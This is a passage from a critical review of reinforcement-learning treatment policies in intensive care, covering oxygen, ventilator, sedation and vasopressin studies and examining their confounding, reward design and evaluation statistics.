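Zheng and colleagues trained the policy on three hospitals and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until they had tested it on all four. The policy's recommended oxygen flow was within 5 litres a minute of the actual flow 29% of the time and within 10 litres 44% of the time. Zheng and colleagues call a difference of less than 10 litres "consistent", although this would include a nasal cannula at 2 litres and a face mask at 11. For most decisions, the records therefore did not contain the outcome of following the policy, and the Cox model had to predict it.

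In their main text, they list the model's predictors as demographics, vital signs and laboratory tests. A model with only those predictors would give the same risk of death whatever flow the policy advised. The supplement by Zheng and colleagues resolves this: oxygen flow was a predictor too. With a for the flow and x for the patient's other predictors, their formula amounts to:

predicted 7-day mortality = 1 − exp( −H₀ × exp(βx + θa) )

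H₀ is the baseline hazard added up over seven days. To evaluate the policy, an analyst replaces the doctor's oxygen flow with the policy's and recalculates the mortality. Zheng and colleagues describe no model of how blood oxygen or acidity would respond to the new flow, so the other predictors presumably kept their recorded values.

In the model fitted to all the hospitals together, θ is 0.01. An extra ten litres of oxygen a minute therefore multiplies the hazard by exp(0.1), or 1.11, about as much as five more years of age. Because θ is positive, the best policy under the model is to give no oxygen, which is the extreme-dose problem of Cox models. The estimated mortality for that policy would have been a useful control. If it had come out below the doctors' 7.94%, as this coefficient implies, readers would have known not to trust the model on oxygen.

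The reported gain is also much larger than this coefficient suggests. The last column below shows the mortality the formula gives if every patient's flow changes by the average change for their group.

| Patients | Average flow, doctors → policy (L/min) | Reported mortality, doctors → policy | Mortality under the policy from the published coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.5 → 19.2 | 7.9% → 5.4% | 7.8% |
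| Aged 80 or over | 19.0 → 14.3 | 21.7% → 15.9% | 20.8% |
| Asthma or chronic obstructive lung disease | 19.7 → 15.6 | 17.7% → 12.0% | 17.0% |
| Aged 50–65 | 22.3 → 25.5 | 1.7% → 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Diabetes | 20.3 → 25.2 | 8.3% → 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Stroke | 15.9 → 21.8 | 13.0% → 9.2% | 13.7% |

In the last three groups, estimated mortality fell even though the policy advised more oxygen and the coefficient implies that more oxygen means more deaths. This could happen if the policy sharply cut the flow for the patients at highest risk and raised it for the others. But lowering overall mortality from 7.94% to 5.37% would require an average cut of about 40 litres a minute, weighted by predicted risk. The doctors' average flow was only half that. Rounding in the published coefficient could reduce the required cut to about 27 litres a minute, which is still more than the average flow.

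The models fitted for each held-out hospital may have had larger or even negative coefficients, but the supplement gives only the pooled model, so readers can't check. In any case, each model would favour the same direction of change for every patient in its test hospital, so it could not confirm that patients with diabetes need more oxygen and patients over 80 need less.

The published averages are also inconsistent. Estimated mortality fell by 2.40 percentage points in men and 0.81 in women, but by 2.57 in all patients. The overall reduction cannot be larger than the reductions in both sexes unless Zheng and colleagues averaged the figures in different ways.

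The reported precision is doubtful too. The standard error of the average flow is 0.07 litres a minute. If each of the 1,372 patients counted once, the standard deviation of their flows would be only 2.6 litres a minute, which is implausible for flows that ranged from 0 to 60. Zheng and colleagues probably counted every measurement as a separate observation, although measurements from the same patient are correlated. If they did the same for mortality, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction, 2.08 to 3.06 percentage points, is too narrow.

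### What the flow coefficient absorbed

The coefficient for flow would probably be positive even if oxygen saved lives. Suppose two patients both have an arterial oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg. One breathes 33% oxygen through a nasal cannula at 3 litres a minute, and the other breathes 80% oxygen from a high-flow device at 50 litres a minute. The second patient needs far more oxygen to reach the same pressure, which means their lungs are much worse. Doctors measure this by dividing the arterial oxygen pressure by the inspired oxygen fraction, which gives about 240 for the first patient and 100 for the second.

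The Cox model includes arterial oxygen pressure but not the inspired fraction, the other half of the ratio. Flow is the closest substitute in the model, so its coefficient probably reflects how badly the lungs are working. Replacing 50 litres with 3 in the formula makes the second patient look like the first, with healthier lungs and the same blood oxygen. In reality, turning down her oxygen would lower her blood oxygen without making her lungs any healthier.

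The Cox model also lacked other signs of severity. The only vital signs Zheng and colleagues list as candidates are temperature and systolic blood pressure, so the model leaves out breathing rate, one of the clearest signs that a patient is struggling. Oxygen saturation was a candidate, but their automatic selection procedure dropped it. The final model also omits the oxygen device and any record of other illnesses. *High-Flow Nasal Cannula Outside the ICU*, a systematic review, rated most of its observational studies at moderate to serious risk of bias, with confounding by indication among the main reasons.

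Adding the missing measurements would not remove all of the bias, because oxygen given one day affects the next day's measurements. Doctors use Tuesday's blood oxygen reading to choose Tuesday's flow, so leaving that reading out confounds the estimated effect of Tuesday's flow. But Monday's oxygen also affects that reading, so holding the reading fixed in an ordinary regression hides part of the benefit of Monday's oxygen.

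Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time and warned that standard regression is biased in this situation. They recommended methods built for it, such as weighting patients at each step by the inverse of their probability of getting the treatment they received. Sixteen of the studies reported an odds or hazard ratio both with and without an adjustment for this feedback. The adjustment reversed the direction of the estimated effect in three, moved the estimate closer to no effect in eight and further from it in two, and made little difference in the other three.

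Some of the policy's advice may still be right. It recommended about 4 litres a minute less oxygen for patients with asthma or chronic obstructive lung disease, which fits the lower saturation target for chronic obstructive lung disease. But a model with a positive flow coefficient would predict better survival from the same cut in any group, so its prediction is not evidence that the cut helps these patients. *Risk factors for adverse outcomes during mechanical ventilation of 1152 COVID-19 patients*, which analysed similar data from Dutch hospitals, treats its predictors as associations, not causal effects.

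### Validation that does not test the treatment effect

Zheng and colleagues supported the Cox model with several statistics that all compare its predictions with what happened to patients under their doctors' care. The concordance index was 0.83, so the model ranked patients' risks well. Oxygen flow contributes little to that ranking. A difference of 30 litres a minute changes the logarithm of the hazard by 0.3, the same as 15 years of age, and age is only one of 15 other predictors. If the flow coefficient were −0.01 instead of 0.01, the concordance would probably fall only slightly, but the model would then predict the lowest risk for every patient at the highest possible oxygen flow.

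Testing the model on a separate hospital doesn't solve this problem. Doctors in all four hospitals gave more oxygen to sicker patients, so a model that uses oxygen flow as a proxy for severity in three of them will also predict well in the fourth.

The cosine similarity between predicted and actual survival was above 99.9%. This statistic treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the angle between them; 100% means they point in the same direction. It is almost useless when most patients survive. Suppose 99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 94 and 92% of patients are still alive on seven successive days. A model that predicts no deaths gives 100% for each day, and its cosine similarity with these figures is 99.97%. If the comparison is between individual patients, with 1 for survival and 0 for death, giving everyone the same prediction scores about 96% when 92% survive.

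Zheng and colleagues also misread their paired chi-squared test. They report a p-value below 0.0001 and conclude that true and predicted survival do not differ significantly. If the null hypothesis was that the two agree, a p-value that small is evidence that they differ.

The usual paired test compares the counts of two kinds of error. If a model wrongly predicts death for 60 patients and survival for 20, the test statistic is (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20. This gives a p-value of about 0.00001, which shows that the model predicts too many deaths. A large p-value would not prove that the model is accurate. With 50 errors of each kind, the statistic is zero even though the model is wrong about 100 patients.

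A better check is whether a model can reproduce the result of a randomised trial. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* used MIMIC-IV to estimate how albumin, a protein given with intravenous fluids, affects 28-day mortality in sepsis. The estimates came to match those from trials as the analysts adjusted for more of the confounders that experts had identified. Allowing patients too long to start treatment also biased the estimates, because only those who survived long enough to receive albumin could be counted as treated.

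Trials could test the oxygen model in the same way. It predicts that moving a patient from a mask at 15 litres a minute to a high-flow device at 50 would multiply the hazard by exp(0.35), a 42% increase. *High-flow nasal cannula oxygen versus conventional oxygen therapy for acute respiratory failure* identified six randomised trials of roughly this comparison, with 2,509 COVID-19 patients. The two devices can deliver different oxygen fractions, so the comparison would be imperfect, but a large discrepancy between the prediction and the trial results would show that the coefficient does not measure the effect of treatment.

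### The U-shaped plot

Zheng and colleagues also plotted seven-day mortality against the difference between advised and actual oxygen flow. Mortality was lowest, at 1.7%, where the difference was smallest, and it rose when patients received either more or less oxygen than advised. They infer that both too much and too little oxygen harmed patients, and they repeat in the abstract that mortality was lowest where doctors' choices matched the policy.

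It is unclear whether the plot shows observed or estimated mortality, because the text uses the first term and the caption uses the second. If the mortality is observed, the plot has the usual weakness of agreement analysis, because doctors and the policy may have agreed mostly about mildly ill patients. If it is estimated, the curve consists of the Cox model's own predictions and can't be used to check that model. Mortality could still rise on both sides, because the policy and the doctors may disagree most about old or very ill patients, whose predicted risk is high at any flow.

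Another problem is that the study averaged the difference between the oxygen given and the oxygen advised over each patient's whole stay. A patient who received 20 litres more than advised one day and 20 litres less the next has an average difference of zero and counts as a perfect match.

Smit and colleagues found this evaluation method in 13 of the 26 reinforcement learning studies in their review that used real patients' records, and nine of those 13 used no other. Like Gottesman and colleagues, Smit's team recommends avoiding it.

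### The authors' case and the later reviews

Zheng and colleagues argue that their evaluation adjusts for several confounders and predicts accurately in hospitals left out of training. Estimated mortality fell in every subgroup, which they take as a sign that the policy works consistently. But Cox models of the same form produced all those estimates, so a shared error would affect every subgroup.

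They also argue that the higher flows for patients with diabetes or a previous stroke fit earlier clinical findings. In one study they cite, 60% of diabetic COVID-19 patients needed oxygen, compared with 26.9% of the others. This shows that diabetic patients were more often ill enough to need oxygen, but not that they would have done better on more than their doctors gave them.

The estimated oxygen saving is modest and uncertain. A reduction of 1.28 litres a minute is about 6% of the average flow, but that flow includes air as well as oxygen, so a policy could lower it and still use more oxygen. At 40 litres a minute, a high-flow device set to 30% oxygen draws about 5 litres of pure oxygen a minute from the hospital's supply, while at 90% it draws about 35.

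The limitations that Zheng and colleagues list include the small sample, the many missing values and the fact that their patients may have been unrepresentative. They say that validating the policy would require a trial that randomly assigns patients to its advice or to clinicians' choices. This is sound, but it doesn't fit well with their conclusion that the policy's recommendations "significantly reduce the mortality rate".

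Later reviewers found similar problems across the field. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 articles published up to March 2022. Every article reported that the learned policy outperformed clinicians, but all the comparisons used past records, and none showed that patients had done better. Otten and colleagues rated all 36 at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers had evaluated their policies.

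In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) studied policies for setting PEEP and the inspired oxygen fraction in intubated COVID-19 patients. They also proposed cross off-policy evaluation to check such policies, and filters to restrict what a policy may recommend.

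## Studies of ventilator settings, sedation and other drugs

Zheng and colleagues' policy chose only the oxygen flow. A patient on a ventilator needs several settings that affect one another, along with sedatives and often vasopressors, and researchers have trained policies for all of these. In the studies below, researchers trained policies on past records and estimated what they would have achieved, but did not use them to treat patients. Each claim is therefore only as reliable as the reward and the scoring method.

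### The first ventilator policies

Peine and colleagues built VentAI from 11,943 episodes of ventilation in MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston database that covers 2001 to 2012. The patients had spent at least 24 hours in a ventilation mode where the clinician sets the size of each breath. A clustering program used 44 measurements to sort the patients' conditions into 650 states. Every four hours, for up to three days, the policy picked one of seven ranges for each of three settings: tidal volume, PEEP and inspired oxygen fraction. That makes 343 possible treatments in each state, and about 223,000 state-treatment pairs in total. The training records contained roughly 109,000 decisions, about one for every two pairs.

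Peine and colleagues trained 500 versions of their model with a terminal reward of ±100 and scored them by weighted importance sampling. The best had an estimated return of 91.98 on the test patients (the abstract gives 83.3), compared with 51.1 for the clinicians. The difference is 40.9 points on a scale from −100 to +100, not the 40.9% improvement they report.

Without discounting, VentAI's return of 91.98 means that 4% of patients die, and the clinicians' 51.1 means that 24% die. Only 15.8% of the patients died within 90 days, so the clinicians' estimated return understates how well they did. VentAI's lead shrinks from 40.9 points to 20.9 when the comparison is with what Peine and colleagues call observable clinician behaviour. Discounting might explain part of the clinicians' low figure, but it would make VentAI's harder to believe. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the test patients'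 average of about 15 steps, a policy that saved everyone would score only about 87, which is below VentAI's 91.98. Peine and colleagues warn against reading an exact death rate from the return.

Much of VentAI's advice resembles protective ventilation. It chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 millilitres per kilogram three times as often as clinicians did, and oxygen fractions above 55% less than half as often. It also chose smaller breaths far more often than clinicians did. The published percentages imply that clinicians used 2.5 to 5 millilitres per kilogram in about 47 of 36,225 test decisions, while VentAI chose that range in about 2,450. VentAI also chose breaths below 2.5 millilitres per kilogram in 218 more decisions than clinicians did. About 2 millilitres per kilogram of any breath fills only the airways, where no gas exchange takes place, so some of these breaths would barely have ventilated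 the lungs.

VentAI would also have changed the settings more often than the clinicians did. For one 82-year-old man who died, it would have made 25 changes in three days, compared with the clinicians' 5. Peine and colleagues report a reward of +98 for VentAI's course of treatment, but this is a prediction, because nobody ventilated him that way. They see the frequent changes as a sign of individual care. That is possible, but VentAI's policy stores separate advice for 650 states, so its recommendations can also change when a small shift in one measurement moves the patient into a neighbouring state.

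A year later, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem of rarely tried treatments with a policy called DeepVent. It chose the same three settings and learned from 90-day survival in MIMIC-III, with small extra rewards when a severity score improved. Its method, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

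penalty = log[ Σ exp(Q(s, a)) ] − Q(s, recorded action)

DeepVent's training penalty is the natural log of the sum of e^Q over every available action, minus the Q-value of the recorded action. Suppose there are two actions, the recorded one with a Q-value of 0.4 and a rarely tried one with a Q-value of 1.0. The penalty is log(1.49 + 2.72) − 0.4, or 1.04. Lowering the rare action's value to 0.4 reduces the penalty to 0.69. Training therefore pushes down high values that few records support. Kondrup and colleagues reported that DeepVent recommended settings within the ranges that trials support and scored higher than the clinicians in fitted Q-evaluation.

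A conservative method protects against overrating untried treatments, but it does not correct for confounding in the treatments clinicians did try. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* applied the same method to steroid doses, reports this limitation in its own policy, and describes the policy's advice as hypothesis-generating.

### A ventilator policy with the opposite advice

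Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a policy called EZ-Vent on 21,595 patients in the eICU database and tested it on 5,105 in MIMIC-IV. The policy chose among 18 combinations of low, medium and high levels of three ventilator settings during the first 48 hours. A second network estimated how likely clinicians were to choose each combination, and the policy could not pick the unlikely ones. Each time step lasted four hours, or less if blood oxygen dropped or blood acidity left its normal range, when a doctor would probably intervene.

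The reward combined hospital survival with mean blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Survival earned a and death −a/2. Each step earned b if mean blood pressure was between 70 and 80 mmHg and −b/2 if it was not, plus c if saturation was between 94 and 98% and −c/2 if it was not. The researchers tuned a, b and c during training.

With the penalties halved, a patient whose saturation is in range 49% of the time earns an average of 0.49c − 0.51 × c/2, or 0.235c, per step. The total therefore grows with time on the ventilator, up to the 48-hour limit, and a patient who comes off after 24 hours earns half as much as one who stays on for 48. The policy does not decide when to remove the tube, but its settings may affect how soon the patient is ready.

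The researchers estimated mortality from a curve relating returns to recorded deaths, as Raghu and colleagues did. In eICU, they estimated mortality of 12.1% under EZ-Vent and 14.3% under the clinicians. In MIMIC-IV, the estimates were 29.1% and 30.6%. But they also report hospital mortality of 18.2% (3,934 deaths) among the eICU patients. The unexplained difference of 3.9 percentage points between this figure and the 14.3% estimated for clinicians is larger than the 2.2-point reduction claimed for EZ-Vent.

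The same method gave an estimated mortality of 15.2% in eICU for a control policy that picked settings at random, less than one percentage point worse than the clinicians. For a control policy that always used the most common combination of settings, it gave 17.5%. Because the method rates random settings as safer than the most common ones, it is a poor guide to whether EZ-Vent is safer than either.

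The 95% confidence interval for EZ-Vent's eICU mortality, 12.07% to 12.13%, is also impossibly narrow. Even if doctors had treated all 21,595 patients under the policy and counted the deaths, chance alone would have made the interval about 0.9 percentage points wide.

Missing data may have added to these problems. About two thirds of the eICU patients had gaps in their data, and for those patients the program filled in a median of 87% of the values. It used the most recent earlier value if there was one and otherwise the value from the next time step, which a doctor could not have known at the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the records may not capture all the relevant variables and call for trials before anyone uses the policy.

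EZ-Vent recommended high tidal volumes and low PEEP more often than clinicians did, in mild, moderate and severe illness. VentAI had recommended lower volumes and avoided the lowest PEEP range. Both teams rewarded survival and used the same national database and different releases of the same Boston database. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that low volumes with high PEEP, the standard approach to severe lung injury, may not suit every patient. This is reasonable, since most patients on ventilators do not have that condition. But the two policies differ in their average advice for broadly similar patients, and each team reported that its policy scored better than clinicians in both databases.

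### VentPilot

More recent projects no longer use survival alone as the reward. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions and Clinically Aligned Rewards* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls six ventilator settings and is rewarded for ventilator-free days and for meeting physiological targets. VentPilot (Lee and colleagues, *Journal of Intensive Care*, October 2026) also takes intensive care doctors' preferences into account.

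The study covered 4,296 adults. The team used 3,002 to develop the policy, 283 in Seoul for internal validation and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic for external validation. In a weighted comparison, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians, but that result is in units of reward, not ventilator-free days.

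These differences are very large. In the ARMA trial, described earlier, the lower death rate with small tidal volumes corresponds to about 1.7 more ventilator-free days per patient. VentPilot's smaller figure is nearly twice that and its larger one almost three times, although VentPilot only adjusts settings that doctors already adjust. If survivors average 20 ventilator-free days, a gain of 5.0 days from survival alone would require 25 more survivors per hundred patients.

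A simpler explanation is that doctors agreed with VentPilot more often when the patient was doing well. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) raises this possibility. The essay, by a researcher whose group works on similar methods, points out that statistical weighting can adjust only for differences the hospital recorded, and that the larger gain came from the smaller group. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of past records and call for clinical evaluation of its safety, usability and effects.

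The Mayo Clinic result makes it unlikely that the association came from a quirk of one hospital's database or from chance in a group of 283. But doctors in both Seoul and Minnesota probably find it easier to follow a standard course with patients who are recovering, which could produce the same association at both hospitals.

### Sedation

Sedation studies have used survival as a reward less often, because the immediate aims of sedation are comfort, stable breathing and an early end to ventilation. Prasad and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to decide when to take patients off the ventilator and how much sedative to give. Their reward favoured stable vital signs and less time on the ventilator, and penalised having to reinsert the breathing tube. They trained the policy on data from patients whom the hospital had discharged successfully.

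Leaving out patients who died can make a dangerous treatment look good. Suppose 100 patients get heavy sedation, 20 die, and the other 80 come off the ventilator after three days on average. Another 100 get light sedation, and all survive and come off after four days on average. Among survivors, heavy sedation saves a day. A program trained only on survivors would choose it, and evaluating the program on discharged patients could not reveal the 20 deaths. Prasad and colleagues found that patients were reintubated less often when their care agreed with the policy, but this comparison also left out patients who died, and it has the usual weakness of agreement analysis.

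The method that Yu and colleagues (2019) used to infer the weights of their goals from clinicians' decisions is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a common version, the program assumes that clinicians choose treatments with higher Q-values more often:

probability of choosing a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The Q-values depend on the weights given to each goal, and the program searches for weights that make the recorded choices likely. Suppose that removing the tube today instead of tomorrow saves 10 hours on the ventilator but raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. Clinicians remove it today in 73% of such cases, so the odds are 2.7 to 1 and their logarithm is about 1. If each hour saved is worth u and each point of failure costs v, then:

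10u − 5v = 1

Several pairs of weights fit this equation, including u = 0.2 and v = 0.2, u = 0.5 and v = 0.8, and u = 0.1 and v = 0. The last pair would mean that clinicians don't mind failures at all. Decisions about patients with different risks would narrow the range of possible weights, but some ambiguity always remains. For example, adding the safe shaping reward that Ng, Harada and Russell described leaves the best policy unchanged, so clinicians' decisions cannot show whether they have such a reward in mind.

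This ambiguity may explain why the weights inferred by Yu and colleagues matched clinicians' sedative doses about as often as equal weights did. Inverse reinforcement learning also treats habits as goals. If nurses keep patients deeply sedated at night because fewer staff are on duty, the program may infer that deep sedation at night is good for patients. Researchers can inspect the inferred weights and ask clinicians whether they recognise them, but the method gives no evidence that pursuing the inferred goals would save more patients.

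Eghbali and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded their algorithm for keeping blood pressure in a target range while maintaining sedation. Propofol, a common sedative, lowers blood pressure within minutes, so it is much easier to link a dose to a change in blood pressure than to a death two weeks later. But a vasopressor given at the same time can hide the drop in pressure, and good blood pressure does not show whether a patient has delirium or will have lasting weakness.

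A different Lee and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium in critically ill patients* (2024), targeted delirium itself. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that leaves patients easier to wake than propofol does. They developed their policy on 2,416 patients and tested it on 270 from another hospital, where its estimated return was 0.186, compared with −0.436 for the clinicians. They concluded that the policy might help to prevent delirium but needed further evaluation. Delirium is hard to score from records because staff cannot test a patient who is too deeply sedated to respond. If missing tests count as freedom from delirium, heavier sedation will appear to prevent it.

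### Vasopressin in septic shock

The most prominent study of drugs in this field concerns vasopressin, a hormone that doctors add when noradrenaline alone does not maintain blood pressure in septic shock. It covers only the decision to start the drug, whereas the AI Clinician, a well-known 2018 policy, chooses doses of fluids and vasopressors. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used fitted Q-iteration to train a rule that makes this decision every hour. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 other American hospitals.

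The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients in the outside hospitals, where clinicians had given it to 31%. It recommended starting vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while clinicians had started it at 0.37. After adjustment, the odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high when care matched the rule. If matching the rule for the whole stay caused this reduction in odds, it would lower mortality in these hospitals from 40.6% to about 36%.

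#### What the reward favours

The reward subtracts 20 points for a death. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive care clinicians, lists the other terms: one point for each hour of survival, one for a fall in blood lactate, one for raising low blood pressure to 65, three for a fall in the SOFA score and one for a fall in the noradrenaline dose.

Patients stop earning survival points when their record ends, which happens at recovery from shock, discharge from intensive care or 120 hours. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who goes to a ward after 24 hours scores the same on survival as one who dies after 44 hours, because the second patient earns 44 points and loses 20 for dying. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, at about 22.8 against 21.4. A patient who dies after 120 hours in shock scores about 64, three times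 as much as one who recovers in a day.

The other terms may favour vasopressin directly. The drug raises blood pressure and lets nurses reduce noradrenaline, whether or not it improves survival. SOFA gives four points for a noradrenaline dose above 0.1 and three for a lower dose, but does not count vasopressin. Replacing some noradrenaline with vasopressin can therefore improve the score without any change in the patient's organs.

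The rewards are also based on changes over the next six hours for SOFA and the next four for noradrenaline. If the program compares each hour with the hour six hours later, one lasting fall in SOFA counts in six successive hours and earns 18 points. A lasting fall in noradrenaline would add four more, and the total of 22 would more than offset the 20-point penalty for a death. The Bottom Line similarly objects that these forward-looking rewards double-count effects that the Q-value already includes.

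In *ABC’S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) also warn that small repeated rewards may outweigh death, and propose repeating the analysis with weights that make this impossible. Kalimouttou and colleagues did repeat it, but with equal weights, which made death count for even less. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant in that analysis or in one with two-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11).

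These faults in the reward would explain why the rule recommends vasopressin so often, but they alone do not refute the link with survival, which Kalimouttou and colleagues measured from recorded deaths. They also reported a return 31 points higher by weighted importance sampling. The mortality part alone is 29 points, more than the entire penalty for death, so it must use another scale or include points for survival. Either way, the figure can't be converted into lives saved.

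#### How strong the link with survival is

The odds ratio comes from an improved form of agreement analysis. For each hour, Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether the clinician's action matched the rule. They then weighted patients by inverse probability, as Smit and colleagues recommend, so that those whose treatment was unusual for their condition counted more. The weighting corrects for severity of illness as far as the records show it. Most earlier agreement analyses did not attempt this correction.

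They also calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of risks, here 0.90. Its inverse, 1.11, goes into the formula for the E-value:

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

A hidden factor that made matching care 1.46 times as likely, and death less likely by the same ratio, could therefore account for the whole association. A ratio of 1.27 would be enough to move the edge of the confidence interval to no effect. Murray and colleagues list several possible factors that the study did not record, including the choice of antibiotics and successful control of the source of infection. For example, a team that drains an abscess promptly may also start vasopressin promptly. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may partly be a sign of closer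 attention.

The result for kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, is another reason for caution. The odds of needing it were 0.47 times as high when care matched the rule (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.49). Vasopressin may protect the kidneys, but halving the odds is a much larger effect than the one on deaths. The interval is also too narrow for the number of patients. At most 1,923 of the outside patients had this therapy, which would give an interval of about 0.43 to 0.51 even with an ideal split between matched and unmatched care.

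Several of the study's own checks support its result. The result was similar in three outside databases. As expected, care that matched the rule did not predict whether patients died in an odd or even hour. Starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock for everyone showed no benefit. If the rule's apparent benefit had come only from attentive doctors giving vasopressin early, this last test might have shown a benefit too. But the confidence intervals for the odd-or-even-hour and two-hour checks, 0.94 to 1.44 and 0.94 to 1.30, are wide enough that a bias as large as the effect could have gone undetected.

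The exact timing also seems to matter less than the main result suggests. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also advised it, only 14% got it in the hour the rule advised. Among patients whose clinicians had started it within 12 hours, agreement with the rule made no clear difference. Hospitals would not need a learned policy if a simple rule did as well. The study tested three simple rules, such as waiting until lactate exceeds 4 millimoles per litre, and all three did worse than the clinicians. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start the drug later than current evidence supports, and suggest starting it at a noradrenaline dose above 0.25 or after six hours of shock instead.

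Local habits may also have shaped the rule. Clinicians in the California hospitals that supplied the training data started vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.14, compared with 0.6 in the Pittsburgh group that supplied most of the outside patients. A program trained where early vasopressin is normal has many examples of it to learn from, and its advice will look early in Pittsburgh whether or not starting earlier is better.

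Randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs make a large effect less likely but don't exclude it. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). At the mortality of the OVISS hospitals, that is about two fewer deaths per hundred patients, with a range from five fewer to two more. The OVISS estimate of about five fewer is at the favourable end of this range. However, the trials tested whether to give vasopressin, while OVISS studied when to start it, so a well-timed drug could do better than the trial average.

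### The case for learning from records

The best argument for this research is that doctors must make these decisions whether or not anyone has tested them. No completed trial has identified the best noradrenaline dose at which to add vasopressin, or the best way to withdraw it, and Kalimouttou and colleagues argue that even a trial with four groups can compare only a few of the possible approaches. VentAI chooses among 343 combinations of settings every four hours, far more than any trial could compare. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from the similar point that trials have not clearly shown which drug is best to add to noradrenaline, and that observational data suggest the answer depends on severity.

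An average result may also hide opposite effects in different patients. Peine and colleagues note that injured lungs contain both healthy and diseased air sacs, so settings that protect one patient may harm another. In VASST, an early trial of vasopressin, the drug seemed to help patients with less severe shock, although the evidence that its effect differed by severity was weak. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that in a second trial, VANISH, doctors started the drug at a median noradrenaline dose of about 0.16, and fewer patients needed kidney replacement therapy. OVISS also favours earlier vasopressin. Agreement between trials and patient records is stronger support than either alone, and it makes earlier vasopressin the most credible suggestion from these studies.

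The third argument is that some results held in other hospitals. VentAI, VentPilot and OVISS all kept an advantage in patients from outside the training hospitals, which rules out mere memorisation of the training data but not an error that every hospital shares. VentAI and EZ-Vent both passed such a test yet give opposite advice, so passing is not enough.

The evidence has nevertheless started to influence clinical advice. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* cites OVISS to support starting vasopressin below the usual range of 0.25 to 0.50. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah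 and Idaho should help settle whether starting vasopressin early reduces deaths, although it does not test the learned rule. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, the hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin at a low vasopressor dose and at one four times as high, and the researchers compare deaths at 28 days.

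The table lists what each team rewarded and how it reached its main claim. Agreement analysis is the basis for VentPilot's claim about ventilator-free days, OVISS's claim of lower odds of death, and Prasad and colleagues' claim of fewer repeat intubations. EZ-Vent's developers also plotted mortality against disagreement with the policy, but they took their death rates from the curve relating returns to deaths.

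| Policy | Reward | Scoring method | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentAI (2021) | ±100 for survival or death | Weighted importance sampling | Return of 91.98, against 51.1 for clinicians |
| DeepVent (2022) | Survival at 90 days, plus changes in a severity score | Fitted Q-evaluation | Higher return than clinicians |
| EZ-Vent (2024) | Hospital survival, blood pressure and saturation | Curve between returns and deaths | Mortality of 12.1% against 14.3%, and 29.1% against 30.6% |
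| VentPilot (2026) | Design includes doctors' preferences | Weighted agreement analysis; fitted Q-evaluation | 5.0 and 3.1 more ventilator-free days; higher return |
| Prasad and colleagues (2017), sedation and weaning | Vital signs, ventilator time, repeat intubation | Agreement analysis | Fewer repeat intubations |
| Yu and colleagues (2019), sedation and weaning | Weights inferred from clinicians' choices | Match with clinicians' doses | 54.2% matched, against 53.5% with equal weights |
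| Lee and colleagues (2024), dexmedetomidine | Prevention of delirium | Off-policy evaluation | Return of 0.186, against −0.436, in a second hospital |
| OVISS (2025) | −20 for death, with points for survival time, blood pressure, lactate, SOFA and noradrenaline | Weighted agreement analysis; weighted importance sampling | Odds of death 0.81 times as high; return 31 points higher |

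## Experiments that change only the reward

VentAI and EZ-Vent gave opposite advice about breath size, but their developers used different patients, algorithms and rewards, so nobody can tell which of these caused the disagreement. A few teams have trained several policies with different rewards while keeping the records and algorithm the same, or nearly the same. These experiments can show how the reward changes a policy's advice. Whether the changed advice would save more patients is harder to establish, because researchers still have to score the policies from past records.

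### Pain relief with and without a penalty for death

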